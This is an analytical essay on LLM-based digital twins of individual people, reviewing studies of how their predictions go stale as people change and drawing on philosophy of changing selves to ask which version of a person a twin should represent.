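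The gain for populations was much larger. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between the spread of the twins' answers and that of the real ones, where 0 means the two are identical. Personal information cut the distance from 0.530 to 0.306 with GPT-5.4. This is not very surprising, because a model with no personal information has little basis for giving different respondents different answers.

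We can't tell how many of the other 47 percent of answers were due to time passing. There was only one cutoff, so we don't know how the same twins would have done on questions from 2022. The questions in the twins' data also differed from the ones in the test, which makes the task hard at any date. All the models came out well after 2023, so the personal data was old but the base model's knowledge of the world was not.

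The panel could support a much better test. Because the recurring surveys repeat their questions, a researcher could build one twin from a person's answers up to 2015, another from those up to 2019 and a third from those up to 2022, with the same amount of data in each. All three would answer the 2023 questions. Any difference between them would come from the age of the data. The person's own earlier answers to the same questions would show how much difference to expect.

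### Telling a twin what has happened since

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested whether twins can adjust to the moment. It used data from COVID-Dynamic, which surveyed people in 16 waves during the pandemic, when circumstances changed unusually fast. Zhang and Ma built a twin for each participant and varied the information about time in the prompt. Some prompts gave a date, some added background on the pandemic, and others described events in the news. A few gave a past date or invented events. If twins can adjust, the correct date and events should make them more accurate.

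The date and event cues made almost no difference to accuracy. In the tenth wave, most accuracy scores were between 0.75 and 0.80. For Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the four models, accuracy stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 whichever cues it received. Two other models varied just as little. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse with past dates and invented events, at 0.736 to 0.749, so the cues had some effect on it. An analysis of all the waves gave similar results. The models had usually recognised the date and the events, and some of their responses mentioned the Black Lives Matter protests or the presidential election.

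This is a test of individual twins, but it doesn't show how fast they go out of date. The models may have had information about the events but failed to predict how they would affect the person. Or the events may have had little effect on most of the answers, so information about them couldn't help much. The second explanation is plausible because most people's survey answers return to a baseline after a disturbance. To decide between the two, we would have to look only at the people whose answers really changed between waves, rather than average over everyone, and check whether their twins' answers changed in the same direction.

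### Personas from 2014 in 2023

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest gap, using Pew Research Center surveys from 2014, 2019 and 2023. A language model turned each respondent's answers into a short written persona, and personas from an earlier survey were then used to answer questions from a later one. Each survey had different respondents, so the test measures populations only and can't show whether a persona still fitted the person it was based on.

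The score is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If 60 percent of real people and 70 percent of the personas say yes, and the rest say no, the distance is half of 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.10, and the score is 0.90.

Personas built from what people did about privacy in 2014 scored 0.676 on questions about what people did in 2023. Personas built from other behaviour questions in the 2023 survey scored 0.780. Fawaz and colleagues attribute the roughly ten-point drop to nine years of change in technology and habits. Personas from 2019 scored 0.782 on the 2023 questions, so a four-year gap did not lower the score.

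Another comparison casts doubt on this explanation. When the 2014 personas answered the 2019 questions, they scored 0.716, against 0.817 for personas from the 2019 survey. That is also a loss of ten points, after only five years. Either privacy behaviour changed a great deal before 2019 and hardly at all afterwards, or something else about the 2014 survey made its personas worse. The 2014 survey drew on a different panel of people and had only 607 respondents, who answered 51 questions each, while the 2023 survey had 5,101 respondents and 131 questions.

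The attitude results suggest that the choice of questions matters at least as much as the age of the answers. Personas built from people's attitudes to privacy in 2014 scored 0.808 on behaviour in 2023, while those built from 2023 attitudes scored only 0.744. The older answers can't have done better because of their age. Fawaz and colleagues conclude that attitudes last longer than behaviour, and they recommend building personas on attitudes and refreshing them regularly with new questions about behaviour. This is sensible because what people do about privacy depends on which devices and services exist. But the ten-point loss is only an uncertain estimate of how much a population's behaviour changed, and doesn't show how far any one person's twin fell behind.

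### Separating starting error from staleness

No study separates the two kinds of error, but a hypothetical example can show what each would contribute. Suppose a twin matches a person's original answer to a yes/no question with probability 0.75, and the person still holds that answer some years later with probability 0.90. Suppose also that the two errors are independent, so people are equally likely to change their minds whether or not the twin was right about them.

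The twin can agree with the person today in two ways. Either it was right originally and the person hasn't changed, which has probability 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, or it was wrong originally and the person has since switched to its answer, which has probability 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. The total is 0.70, so staleness lowers agreement by five points from the original 0.75. If the probability that the person still holds the same answer is 0.70 instead of 0.90, agreement is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, and staleness accounts for 15 of the 40 points of error.

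If the twin starts with accuracy *a* and a fraction *c* of people have changed their answer, staleness lowers its accuracy by *c* × (2*a* − 1). This loss is zero for a twin that only guesses (*a* = 0.5) and *c* for a perfect twin (*a* = 1).

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. With a tenth of people changing, agreement could be as low as 0.65 if the twin had been right about all of them, or as high as 0.85 if it had been wrong about all of them. The true figure may be somewhat above 0.70, because the people who change may often be the ones the twin already had wrong. Jia and colleagues found that twins do best on questions where most people agree and on people whose answers follow common patterns. In the kidney study, people with unstable answers were also the hardest to predict.

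The 0.90 figure also has to reflect only real change in people. If a researcher instead uses the share of people who give the same answer when asked again, random variation in their answers will be counted as the twin being out of date.

### Which error is larger today?

For survey questions about attitudes, a twin's starting error is almost certainly larger than the error added as the person changes. Vaisey and Kiley estimate that over two years, under 1 percent of people change lastingly on most questions, and under 5 percent on any question. If a twin starts with an accuracy of 0.75, this would lower its accuracy by less than half a percentage point on most questions and less than 2.5 points on any. These figures are only a rough guide, because many of the questions have more than two answers, but they are far smaller than the starting error of 25 points.

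Some of the starting error is noise that no twin could remove. Even with that noise excluded, Park and colleagues' best prompted twins were 6.7 points short of the participants' own consistency. That is more than twice the 2.5 points, which is close to a worst case for two years. On the new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, twins could barely tell one person from another, so they had very little individual accuracy to lose over time.

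Better twins would change this. The table shows what happens when one person in ten has changed their answer to a yes/no question, again assuming independence.

| Accuracy when new | Agreement now | Points lost to staleness | Staleness as a share of all error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 5 | 17% |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | 7 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 9 | 64% |

As the twin improves, its starting error shrinks but its loss from staleness grows, because a twin that starts out right about more people can become wrong about more of them when they change. The two are equal at a starting accuracy of about 0.92. Above that, a developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from keeping the data current than from making the first version more accurate.

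It isn't clear how soon twins will get there. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that an earlier version of the interview twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.83, or 0.86 with survey answers added. In the revision, these figures were 0.87 and 0.92. Park and colleagues raised raw accuracy a further 2.4 points, to 75.2 percent, by fine-tuning a model on other participants' answers to the same questions. Progress on Twin-2K-500 has been slower. Zhang and Ma ran its 17 tasks on several newer models and got accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 percent, no real improvement on the original 71.7. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) reorganised each person's answers into a profile of their background, how they make decisions and what they value, which added 1.27 points with one small model and 1.19 with another.

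For some uses, though, staleness is probably already the larger error. All these studies make twins predict answers they don't have on record, which is why the starting error is so large. But many personal twins mostly repeat what their owner has told them. The mother who built a clone for her son uploaded the family rules, so the clone should get most of them right on the first day. If she later moves his curfew from ten to eleven, the clone will keep telling him ten until she updates it.

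## Can a frozen model predict how its person will change?

A model with frozen weights can still change its answers, because its replies also depend on its context. The clone in the curfew example keeps giving a boy his old curfew, but a twin could give a new opinion when its context includes a new event. If events change the twin's opinions as they change its person's, the twin will continue to match the person without any retraining. This is the best reply to Annoni and colleagues' claim that a static model is bound to misrepresent a changing person.

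### Freezing a belief and freezing an update rule

Let b(t) be what a person believes or wants at time t, and let e be new evidence. Then b(t+1) = U(b(t), e), where U is the person's update rule, or how their views change in response to new evidence.

Suppose Maria rates her support for denser housing in her neighbourhood at 4 out of 10. Her rating would rise by one point for every 5 percent she expects it to lower rents, and fall by two points if she expected it to jam the roads. A similar neighbourhood then allows apartment blocks, rents there fall by 15 percent, and Maria's rating rises to 7. A twin that has frozen b still answers 4, but a twin that has frozen U answers 4 + 3 = 7 once someone gives it the rent figures. If news later arrives that the blocks have jammed the roads, Maria and this second twin both drop to 5, without any change to the twin's weights.

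Her neighbour Tom is also at 4, but he objects to tall buildings and doesn't care about rents, so the news about rents leaves him at 4. Maria and Tom give the same answer on the day of the snapshot, so a twin that matches it could have either person's update rule. A new twin's accuracy on current views is therefore weak evidence that it will stay accurate as the person changes. A builder who wants U has to record people's reasons, or examples of how they changed their minds.

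The reply also works only if the twin is told what has happened. News feeds could cover public events and memory systems could supply some private ones, but many events that change people, such as a conversation with a friend, leave no record. Missing one event can also make later predictions wrong. After two events, Maria's belief is U(U(b(t), e₁), e₂), but a twin that missed the first computes U(b(t), e₂), even if its update rule U is correct.

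A harder problem is that U itself may change. If Maria buys an apartment and lets it out, falling rents will cost her money, and evidence that used to raise her support will lower it. In principle, we can always treat the purchase as another event, by putting everything that governs her responses into a larger state and looking for a fixed function that describes how that state develops. That function would cover Maria as a landlord as well as a tenant. But the twin has to learn it from a record that ends before the purchase, and the record may contain no sign of how she would think as a landlord. Some experiences may change people in ways they can't foresee. So the mismatch is avoidable in principle, but avoiding it may take information that no builder has.

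### How well do models predict updates?

The most direct test is *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which describes belief change with the same formula and also supplied the earlier figure for how often people repeat their answers after two weeks. The researchers kept 54 of more than 120 recruits after quality checks. Participants rated their support for universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and denser housing from 1 to 10, and how much various reasons mattered to them from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings under hypothetical changes, such as the authorities keeping camera footage for only two days. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning, in 8 to 20 questions and answers. Language models had to infer people's current views from this material (356 items) and predict their ratings under the hypothetical changes (1,386 items).

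The models were fairly good at current views. The best score was 77.6 percent, against 84.8 percent for participants who answered again after 14 days. On updates, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 68.6 percent, against 85.7 percent for the participants, so the gap grew from 7 points to 17. The human figures come from only 13 people, but the gap on updates is too wide to be due to chance, though chance might explain the gap on current views. A majority-answer baseline scored 58.2 percent on updates, and several models barely beat it.

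The scoring is also generous. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale, or within one on the five-point scale. A twin that still predicted 4 for Maria after she had moved to 6 on the ten-point scale would get full credit. When only exact matches count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 27.4 percent.

An interview helps a great deal if it is with the right person and about the right topic. The table shows how GPT-4o's accuracy varied with the material it received.

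| Material | Current views | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview, same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| Own interview, different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Own interview, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

Giving the model another person's interview was no better than giving it none. The person's own interview on a different topic added about five points for predicting updates and nothing for predicting current views. HugAgent concludes that the models match a question to related remarks in the transcript and don't work out how the person reasons in general. That is a serious problem for the reply, because a twin in use for years will be asked about topics that its interview never covered. But we can't tell how much of the drop a better model could avoid, because nobody tested how well a human judge would predict someone's views on housing after reading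 only what they said about cameras.

Longer interviews barely helped with updates. Going from five question-and-answer pairs to the full interview raised accuracy on current views by 5.2 points but changed accuracy on updates by at most one point in either direction. In a further test with 23 people, the researchers kept the first seven pairs about surveillance and replaced the rest with unrelated talk about the weather. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. When they removed the first seven pairs and kept the rest, accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy apparently depends mostly on a few revealing answers, which tended to come early in these interviews.

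The researchers also measured two kinds of error separately. A model can be wrong about whether a person changes their stance, or it can get the direction wrong when both the person and the model move. On healthcare, GPT-4o got the direction right 88.9 percent of the time but was right about whether a change would happen only 49.4 percent of the time. Participants' own retest scores were 96.7 percent for direction and 80.0 percent for whether a change would happen. The models' usual mistake was to predict no change. These numbers are imprecise, since the reported percentages suggest that the detection score is based on only 47 answers. Still, Huxiu offers the plausible explanation that an interview reveals what someone cares about more readily than how much it would take to change their mind. Maria's interview might well show that she wants lower rents, but not that a fall of 5 percent is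 enough to change her stance.

The newest models in the study date from 2025. Current ones may do better, but GPT-5.1 beat the much older GPT-4o by only four points on updates.

HugAgent measures what people say they would think if something happened, not what they think after it happens. This is its main limit, because people may misjudge their own reactions. A twin with a perfect score would reproduce Maria's forecast of herself, including any mistakes in it.

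### Eight weeks of real news

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing change over real time. The researchers surveyed 1,034 American adults about their finances and the economy in September, October and November 2026, after the language model's training cutoff. Each person's twin contained only their background and their September answers. For each four-week interval, the model compared economic figures and news from the start and the end, and judged whether the difference would make this person more or less optimistic. A fixed rule then set the chance that an answer would change, starting from 30 percent for a large shift, about 2 percent for a small one and zero for none.

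The system predicted changes in the gaps between groups very well. During the second interval, Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and share prices fell. Across 14 comparisons, such as Democrats with Republicans or stockholders with everyone else, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.93, or 0.77 without the three partisan comparisons.

For individuals, however, the predictions were weak. After allowing for where each person started, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.089. That is very unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how people changed. In the quiet first interval, the correlation was 0.005.

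Some of this weakness comes from the difficulty of the task and the limited information the twins received. On each question, between 68 and 85 percent of people gave the same answer four weeks later, and much of the remaining change was probably noise. Even a regression that Lin, Yin and colleagues trained on the actual outcomes reached only 0.034 with the same background information, and 0.168 when they added psychological and financial traits. The twins also received only public news. The follow-up surveys recorded changes in income and major life events, so researchers could test whether adding this information improves the twins' predictions.

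The fixed rule avoids the weakness that HugAgent found. The language model predicts the direction of a change, while the chance of a change comes from how often people in general change. But this gives almost every twin the same chance of changing, so the twins' success with groups doesn't show that they captured each person's own update rule.

### Twins that change too easily

Models can also change too much. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) put twins of 341 people through an experiment that the people had already completed. Each participant rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how several others had rated it, and could then revise their own rating. The twins, which were based only on demographics and personality scores, changed their ratings more than the people did. Their changes correlated only weakly with the real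 ones, and in 11 of 12 models, the others' ratings influenced the twins more than they influenced the people.

Unlike HugAgent, this experiment records actual changes, though within minutes. Proma and colleagues used open models, many of them small, and personas with very little detail, so twins built from long interviews might change their views less readily. Whether a twin changes its views too little or too much seems to depend a good deal on how its builder sets it up.

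A twin's answers can change even when it hasn't been told about any new event. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares two independent answers from the same simulated respondent, with no event in between. With one Qwen model, existing kinds of persona switched sides 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent for real people who answered ten days apart. The paper's own method reduced this to 7.4 percent, and with a Gemma model nearly all the personas switched less often than people. Anyone who gets a new answer after telling a twin about an event should therefore also run the twin several times without the event, to see how often its answer changes anyway.

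### Do simulated personalities change as people's do?

In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 invented personas a personality test. They then described one of 11 life events, such as marriage, unemployment or retirement, had each persona reflect on it in the first person, and repeated the test. In the eight models they tested this way, scores moved between 1.6 and 9 times as much as when the personas took the test twice with no event in between.

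The direction of the changes was much less convincing. Research on people gives an expected direction for 27 combinations of event and trait. The typical response across 11 models matched that direction for 14 and went the opposite way for 13. Traits with no established link to an event changed about as often as traits with an established link. Models did fairly well on promotion, where people tend to become more conscientious and less neurotic. They did worst on retirement. People tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but in every model most of the personas that changed became more conscientious.

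*Do AI Personas Grow?* also reports that only 11 to 16 percent of the shifts fell within the human range, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. That range, 0.035 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, describes average changes, and individuals vary widely around the average. If people's changes had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the low end of the paper's benchmark for human variation, only about 8 percent of people would fall within the range. The personas' lack of variety is more worrying. Their changes had a typical standard deviation of just 0.19, as if nearly all of them followed the same update rule.

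Invented personas have no real counterparts, so these results can't show that a twin of a particular person would change wrongly. They do suggest what a model will default to when the person's data don't cover an event. The timescales also differ, because the personas answered straight after the event, while studies of people follow them for years. The shifts may also be superficial, since in the models that also made concrete decisions before and after an event, changes in test scores and changes in decisions correlated at 0.105 at most.

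### Following someone's beliefs from event to event

To apply an update rule repeatedly, a model must track what the person believed at each stage. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe and want. Dynamic tests of this ability cover beliefs that change over a story or conversation.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six models on invented conversations. In one, a customer called Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. On average, the models identified a character's current belief 63.9 percent of the time and the point at which it changed 67.5 percent of the time. They identified the earlier belief only 27.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. A twin with this weakness might give its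 person's current view correctly but misreport their earlier one.

These were older or smaller models, and specialised systems do far better on a similar test called DynToM. DynToM has 1,100 stories of five scenes each and 78,100 questions, some about how a character's beliefs shift between scenes (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026). *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that explicitly models each character's mental states and carries them forward from event to event. The system answered 96.48 percent of 1,420 DynToM questions correctly, well ahead of the best general-purpose language model.

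Keeping track of beliefs may therefore be a solvable part of the problem. But a careful reader can work out the answers to these tests from the text, because whoever wrote the story decided how the character would react and left enough clues. An interview with Maria, however, may not contain enough information to work out how she will react to becoming a landlord.

### Chatbots that play a future self

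A chatbot that plays an older version of its user is an extreme case of a frozen update rule, because it has to invent the events in the person's life as well as predict how the person responds to them. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people facing a major decision. The user enters two options and talks to photorealistic avatars of their older self, one for each option and a third for an alternative that the system proposes based on the user's goals and values. In *Future You* (2025), 92 people had seven-minute conversations with a chatbot. For most of them, the chatbot played their future self, about 30 years older, through text, voice or a talking avatar. A control group spoke to a neutral voice chatbot.

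That experiment compared psychological effects. An earlier chatbot of this kind reduced anxiety in young adults and made them feel more connected to their future selves. These may be good reasons to use one, but they aren't evidence that the user will become anything like the character on the screen. The fact that users find the character convincing isn't evidence of this either, because they judge it by their present beliefs, and people may underestimate how much they will change. *Struggling with a hard life choice?* (Gupta, 2026) raises the question of what information to give the bots. A person's present goals and values, an obvious choice, describe b(t) and may reveal little about U.

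Waiting thirty years would test only the prediction for the path the user took. If the user accepts a job abroad, the prediction about turning it down can't be checked. The conversation might also make its own prediction come true, for example if an avatar's contentment persuades the user to take the job and make the best of it.

In a better test, researchers would record the predictions now, hide them from the people concerned, and check them after one, five and ten years. One person's outcome is weak evidence of whether a prediction was sound. With thousands of people, researchers could check whether changes the system gave a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time. For a quicker answer, they could take people's answers to a long-running panel survey in the 1990s, use them to simulate those people today, and compare the simulations with the people's current answers. The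 base model would have an unfair advantage, though, because its training data cover the decades in between.

Evidence about what a person would have become in different circumstances is harder to get. When a lottery decides who receives a visa or a school place, researchers can compare winners with losers and check whether the simulated selves differ by the same amount on average, but no study could check the prediction for one particular person.

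## Which version of the person should a twin represent?

Even if a twin could predict its person perfectly at every age, someone would still have to decide which wishes it should follow when they change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a man called Fernando whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires. If he accepts, he can never reverse the decision. Fernando likes the idea now, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Suppose a twin manages his pension and has to answer the offer. More accuracy wouldn't help it choose between Fernando's present and future wishes, because it already predicts both correctly.

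Predicting what Fernando would say is different from deciding whose wishes have authority. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) takes a similar distinction from Kant. We can look at our actions from the outside, as events to explain and predict, or as the people who have to choose them and want to know what would justify them. Data about a person can improve a twin's predictions, but they don't settle what would justify acting on those predictions.

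A twin that only answers surveys just needs to predict the person's answers. A twin that spends money, signs things or tells employees what their boss wants also needs the authority to do so, and picking the right version of the person isn't enough to give it that authority. A secretary may know exactly which contracts her boss would sign and still have no right to sign them. Similarly, correctly predicting that Fernando would agree doesn't mean he has agreed.

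Philosophers have written a good deal about how people should choose when their values may change, but Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that they have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. Most of the arguments below are therefore about promises or choosing for oneself, and applying them to twins takes an extra step.

### The self who built the twin

The person who set up the twin may have given it its instructions precisely because they expected to change. The classic case is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks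 her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly refuse, but only for an unusual reason. Normally, someone to whom we make a promise can release us from it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. If the husband is clear-headed when he releases her, the wife can refuse only if she believes that he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit's theory of personal identity allows this belief. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which weaken over the years. Once they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and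 a later self, although there is no fixed criterion for when a new self begins.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, turns this reasoning against the young man. If the two selves are so different that the older one can't release the wife, then the younger one can't give away the older one's inheritance. Even if the document gives the land away at once, so that the older man never owns it, the young man doesn't own it yet either, and it isn't clear why he should dispose of it. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed in twenty years, and may no longer be the self who made the promise. A frozen twin in her place would avoid this problem, but not the problem of the young man giving away the older man's inheritance.

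So the theory of successive selves is a poor basis for letting an old version overrule the living person. Most people who build a twin aren't trying to bind anyone. The mother who uploaded her family rules so that a clone could advise her son was telling it what she thought that month. There is a case for following old instructions after a person changes their mind only if they meant the instructions to still apply, and even then the case is open to dispute.

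### The present self

The present self is the natural default. It is the only candidate who can complain if the twin gets something wrong, and the only one whose wishes we can check by asking. The example of the general also favours the present self, because only his latest order counts.

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden gives a theoretical reason to think that earlier views have no special standing. He argues that what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed at other times, and that you should treat your own past and future opinions as you would treat other people's. His character Fickle Frank seems to be a counterexample. Frank is a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. He looks irrational, while a conference full of physicists who disagree with one another does not. Hedden attributes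 the difference to evidence rather than to the number of people involved, since the physicists have different evidence and Frank has the same evidence all day.

Hedden's argument uses a teletransporter that vaporises a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what each copy ought to believe from her evidence, without settling that dispute. He concludes that what someone ought to believe doesn't depend on facts about personal identity over time.

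If he is right, a twin has no reason to keep a belief merely because its person used to hold it. The same may not be true of wishes, which the paper doesn't discuss. If you thought a bridge was safe and then see cracks in it, you lose nothing by dropping the old belief. But if you promised to pay for your niece's studies and have stopped caring about them, your promise still seems to give you some reason to pay.

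Critics also object that many activities make sense only over time. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which requires a student to choose a major and stick with it. Podgorski (2016) defends requirements that apply across time, because processes like reasoning take time and can go well or badly. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden allows that there may be such requirements, but only if they derive from more basic requirements about single moments.

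Korsgaard's deeper objection is that nobody can act as a purely present self. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, you couldn't do anything until they agreed, because you have only one body. She thinks something similar is true over time, because careers, friendships and families require years of cooperation between what we might call earlier and later selves. In her words, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." On this view, someone who chooses to study medicine already identifies with the doctor they will be in ten years.

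*Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly, 2008) disputes this line of argument, claiming that Kantian replies to Parfit fail. Even if a person has to plan as a single agent, it doesn't follow that they must keep to the old plan. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which has procedures for making decisions that count as its own. But a state's present legislature can usually repeal an old law, which stays in force until then. A sensible rule for a twin is similar. The present person can change any commitment, and the twin should keep to existing commitments until the person changes them.

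The comparison also helps with the noise in people's answers. "The present self" should mean the person's settled current views, which may take more than one question to establish. If it meant whatever the person said most recently, the twin would have to change its instructions every time its owner gave an uncharacteristic answer.

### The expected future self

Some decisions mainly affect a later self. Pettigrew's Erik can pay £50 this month for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so a twin that bought it because Erik enjoys roller coasters would be making a mistake. To avoid the mistake, the twin only needs to predict his future tastes accurately, because the present Erik presumably doesn't want to pay for a trip he won't enjoy. The example therefore doesn't show that the ninety-year-old has authority over the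 present Erik. Fernando's case is harder, because he cares about charity now and expects to disagree with himself later.

Paul, the philosopher who introduced the idea of a transformative experience, shows what can go wrong when the future self decides. Such an experience teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and changes what you care about. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) asks you to imagine that a single painless bite would make you a vampire for good. All your friends are already vampires and say it's wonderful. But they now have vampires' preferences, so it is hard to know how much their enthusiasm should count for you.

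A more realistic case is someone who is happily child-free. Suppose the evidence shows that people like them become much happier once they have a child and are glad they did. If the aim is to satisfy the future self as fully as possible, this person should have a child, even though the life they value now would end. Paul calls this a kind of self-alienation. A twin that steered its owner towards parenthood for this reason would be serving a future self who will exist only if the owner has a child.

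The twin cannot appeal to the person's later gratitude either. A common test of a nudge (a deliberate push towards one option that leaves the others open) is whether the person approves of it afterwards. In a paper on this test, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's 2019 worry that the person may approve only because the nudge changed their values. A new parent who thanks the twin may likewise be grateful only because the twin's nudge changed their values.

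There is also a practical objection to giving a future self authority based on a twin's forecast. Today's twins predict how individuals will change so poorly, even over a few weeks, that the forecast self is mostly a guess. Paul's own advice is to base such choices on whether you want to discover who you will become. That depends on what you want now, and a forecast can't determine that.

### The better-informed self

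People often say they want something because they are mistaken about the facts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the common assumption that an AI system serves a person well by satisfying their preferences, which they call preference matching. One partial fix is for the system to aim for what the person would want if they knew more or had thought harder.

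Suppose Maria's support for denser housing would rise from 4 to 7 if she learned how far nearby rents had fallen. She hasn't heard the news, and her twin has to vote for her at a residents' meeting. There is a good case that 7 is her real view, because she cares about rents and is wrong about what happened to them. But if there is time, it would be much better to tell her how far rents have fallen and let her make up her own mind.

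Nobody can ask a better-informed Maria what she wants, because she is hypothetical. The present Maria can correct the twin when it is wrong about her current views, but if she objects to its prediction of what she would think after reflection, it can dismiss her objection as a result of the ignorance it was meant to overcome. A developer could defend almost any decision in this way.

More information also can't settle every conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning from value change, where the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Maria the tenant and Maria the landlord could agree on every fact about rents and still want different things. The same may be true of Fernando before and after he retires.

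This idea works better when the twin follows only changes the person already wants to make. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and dislikes jokes, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. A twin that predicts his behaviour would turn down an evening of silly games, while one that follows his wish to change might accept. Giang can confirm that wish today, so the twin doesn't have to invent a wiser Giang to justify accepting.

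### Weighing all the selves

In a blog post about the book, Pettigrew proposes treating yourself as a collective of selves with different values, rather than picking just one. Each self assigns a number to each option. You multiply each number by that self's weight, then add up the results for each option. He averages only the values. For beliefs about the world, he uses the person's current ones, as long as they are rational. A twin that followed this method would give old wishes some weight while keeping its facts up to date.

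Suppose option A is to sell a family house and option B is to keep it. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sell | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.00 | 6.3 |
| B: keep | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.67 | 4.7 |

With equal weights, selling the house scores (2 + 4 + 9)/3 = 5 and keeping it scores (8 + 6 + 3)/3 = 5.67, so the twin should keep it. If the past self gets a weight of 0.1, the present self 0.4 and the future self 0.5, selling scores 0.2 + 1.6 + 4.5 = 6.3 and keeping scores 0.8 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.7. The twin should then sell, although only the weights have changed. If the past self gets no weight, selling scores higher whenever the future self has more than a quarter of the weight, even though the owner currently prefers to keep the house.

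The result therefore depends heavily on the weight given to each self, and making the twin more accurate doesn't determine what those weights should be. The owner could choose them, but the choice would be the present owner's, and they might choose differently next year. The present self would then hold most of the authority that the method was meant to share among all the selves.

#### Comparing values across selves

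The calculation assumes that a 9 from the future self means as much as a 9 from the past self. But values, like temperatures, have no natural unit of measurement. Pettigrew points out that nobody would calculate the Earth's average temperature by combining Celsius readings from the north with Fahrenheit readings from the south.

If we divide the future self's numbers by three, they become 3 for selling and 1 for keeping. They represent the same preferences, because only the unit has changed. But with the second set of weights, selling now scores 0.2 + 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.3 and keeping scores 0.8 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.7, so the twin should now keep the house.

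Asking the owner to rate everything from 0 to 10 at every age wouldn't solve this, because a 9 at 25 may not stand for the same strength of feeling as a 9 at 70. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience*. Pettigrew has proposed a way of matching the scales of different selves, but the entry leaves open whether it works.

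#### Future selves who depend on the choice

The house example also assumes that the future self will be the same whichever option is chosen. That assumption fails in Pettigrew's example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer, which she now rates at 3, and working as a conservation officer, which she rates at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If she goes into conservation, her ratings will stay the same. She will be glad of her choice either way, so asking what the future Aneri would prefer doesn't settle which job to choose.

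Pettigrew's method scores each option using the selves who would live with it. Suppose we ignore her past self, give her present self a weight of α and give her future self the rest. Police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), while conservation scores 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5. Police work scores higher if α is below 5/7 (about 0.71). So even if her present self has twice the weight of her future self, she should, by this method, take the job she now likes less. The method favours options that make people enthusiastic about them, which is dangerous if an AI making the choice can also influence what its owner comes to like.

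Sometimes a person's future self will be unhappy with the choice whichever option she takes. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the novel no longer met them. She would then wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

The encyclopedia also describes Briggs's alternative, which gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in their life over ones they merely would have had. That rules out imaginary selves, but it doesn't help Aneri decide, because her decision determines which preferences she will actually have.

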